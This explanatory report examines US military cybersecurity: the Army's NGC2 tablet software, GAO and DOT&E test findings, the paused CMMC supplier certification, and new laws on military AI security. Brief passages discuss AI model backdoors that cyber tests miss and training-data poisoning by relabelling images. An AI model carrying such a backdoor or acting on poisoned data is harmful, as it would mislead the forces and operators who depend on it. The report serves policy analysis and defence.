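An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. For convenience, they now log in once, and other controls work in the background. If those controls fail, an enemy who captures a tablet may find it still logged in. Russian forces hoped to enter Ukraine's systems this way in 2023.

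In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed NGC2, focusing mainly on its cost and schedule. The Army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The GAO found that the Army had no detailed plan for which units would get the system when and no estimate of its lifetime cost, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations and said the Army had already acted on them. Driscoll wants to finish equipping the units in two or three years, which would leave less time to find flaws before the software reaches most of the Army.

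### What Pentagon testers find

The faults in NGC2 were similar to those found in earlier weapon systems. In October 2018 the GAO reported that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers had found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly every weapon system they tested during development. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A team of two got into another system within an hour and had full control within a day. In one case the developers had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. The GAO didn't name the systems, and some programme officials dismissed the tests as unrealistic.

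One cause, according to a 2021 GAO follow-up, was that three of the five weapons contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, checks whether equipment would work in combat. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office judged six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Only 30 per cent of systems had passed over the previous nine years, but 12 results are too few to establish an improvement. Testers sometimes had orders not to attack certain networks or subsystems, and in ten of 28 evaluations they lacked the data for a full judgement. The report has no chapter on NGC2, which was still a new prototype when the fiscal year ended in September 2025.

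DOT&E also runs a programme in which red teams imitate foreign hackers during military exercises. It supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025. At one Air Force research complex, the assessors found exposed data and worked with the service to fix the problem. They also warned that commanders who move several missions to the same cloud concentrate the risks there. In nine assessments, teams tested the physical security of military sites, and at several they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder onto the network, a risk that disconnecting a cloud from the internet would not remove.

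The red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, or the teams may have fallen behind real hackers. DOT&E says the teams need more resources and that cyber testers need more expertise in subjects including cloud systems and AI-based attack and defence.

Testing the AI itself is less advanced. DOT&E's assessors are still developing methods and tools for it with universities, contractors and research centres. USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development, also describes the necessary methods as "still emerging". Testers can check whether a login page rejects a wrong password, but they can't test a vehicle detector on every scene it might have to process. A system could therefore pass a cyber test and still contain a model backdoor. DARPA's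 SABER programme is one attempt to address this problem.

### Certifying the suppliers

The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to protect the companies that design weapons, because testing a finished weapon doesn't protect them. The certification level a supplier needs depends on the information it handles.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who checks, as planned |
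|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | Usually an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, for the most important programmes | 110 plus 24 | An outside assessor, then a government team |

Companies that sell the Pentagon only ordinary commercial products are exempt from its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC covers a contractor's own computers, not the products it delivers, so certifying Anduril would not have revealed the faults in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2).

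The first phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, began on 10 November 2025 and lets the Pentagon demand self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Many Level 2 contractors would have needed an outside assessor from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement in July (Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Self-assessments continue, and contractors must still protect sensitive data (Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*). The Pentagon also carries out some checks itself.

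A Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the outside CMMC assessments were still on hold in December. That month, a Florida assessment firm sued over the pause, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed the public process for changing rules (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). The firm has a financial interest because such companies earn their money from the assessments.

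Contractors that assess their own security can overstate their scores. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points on a scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. A consultant later told it that the correct score was minus 142, but it didn't report this for almost a year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) summarises two industry surveys that suggest other firms may also overrate themselves. The companies behind the surveys sell compliance products or services, so they benefit from such a finding.

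MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity company, already had CMMC Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause. Suppliers that have given up on certification are probably less likely to answer such a survey.

### The argument about cost

Small suppliers object that certification costs more than their defence work is worth. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion, and cites government research suggesting that many companies would leave the defence industry. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000, not counting the security measures.

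There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counts around 100 and quotes experts who want thousands. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, describes the shortage as one of the Pentagon's reasons for the pause. The Pentagon had expected more than 70,000 companies to need an outside assessment eventually. To assess them all every three years, each of the 100 assessors would have had to finish about one company per working day.

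Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create CMMC, replied that this was no time to loosen the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*). Supporters can also point out that contractors with sensitive data have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, so much of the expense is for work they had already promised to do.

That is a good answer to complaints about the security measures, but it doesn't produce more assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of more than 1,100 responses to the Pentagon supported the pause, which is unsurprising because they came from contractors affected by the programme. Kirsten Davies, the current chief information officer, also wants to rely less on checks at a single point in time. A three-year certificate is indeed weak evidence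 that a network is secure when hackers using AI agents could take it over in three hours. But frequent self-assessment would not stop companies from overstating their scores.

### Laws on AI security

Congress has begun to regulate the security of military AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to develop a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in its AI models. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, goes much further. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt an AI security policy that covers tampering, theft of models and attacks through suppliers. It also required a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon, covering risks that include data poisoning. The act bars the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems, with some exceptions, and contains the ban on engineers in China that followed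 the "digital escort" affair.

The framework will protect a model only once the Pentagon writes it into contracts and somebody checks that companies comply. Congress suggested adding it to existing schemes such as CMMC. The 180-day period ended in mid-June 2026, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments within a month.

Britain also has separate rules for suppliers and for AI. In 2025 its Ministry of Defence launched Defence Cyber Certification, a four-level scheme in which independent certification bodies check a supplier's organisation. JSP 936, a ministry directive from November 2024, sets requirements for AI systems in British defence, including security and testing throughout a system's life. A British defence AI project may need to meet both sets of rules.

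### The known ways in

The table compares the American supplier rules with the routes that hackers have used or, in the case of training data, could use.

| Way in | What suppliers with sensitive data must do | What the rules miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edge devices | Install fixes, monitor the network boundary, keep logs | Zero-days, and malware on appliances that cannot run security software |
| Stolen logins | Use a second login check for network access | Tokens stolen after login, and keys stolen from a cloud company |
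| Personal accounts | Limit the use of outside systems and train staff | Employees' private email, and former employees |
| Trusted suppliers | Pass the rules on to subcontractors that handle the same data | Makers of ordinary commercial software and equipment |
| Training data | Restrict access, if the data counts as sensitive | Wrong labels, and data that the government has not marked as sensitive |

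The rules work best against hackers who use known flaws and weak passwords, as APT28 did against many of the companies that send aid to Ukraine. A supplier that met all 110 requirements would also have a better chance of noticing an intruder. But the requirements set no minimum time for keeping logs, so a company can pass even if it deletes its logs long before it would discover an intrusion like those involving BRICKSTORM.

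Contractors must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. This rule does not help if nobody notices the intrusion or if it happens in an engineer's private email account.

The exemption for commercial products leaves a large gap. A small machine shop with military drawings needs Level 2, but the maker of its firewall may need no certificate. A flaw in that firewall could expose thousands of shops like it. The law firms and software companies that the BRICKSTORM hackers often targeted are also outside the scheme unless they handle protected information for a defence contract. The Pentagon still uses the 2020 version of the underlying NIST standard, so CMMC doesn't yet require the section on supply-chain risk that NIST added in 2024.

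Training data is the least protected of the five. The standard exists to keep information secret, so a contractor could meet every requirement while a dishonest employee relabelled pictures of tanks as lorries. Secrecy rules may not apply if the pictures came from public sources. Contractors complain that officials mark sensitive information inconsistently, which makes it harder to know which datasets to protect. The AI framework that Congress ordered could fill this gap by requiring labelling records and spot checks.
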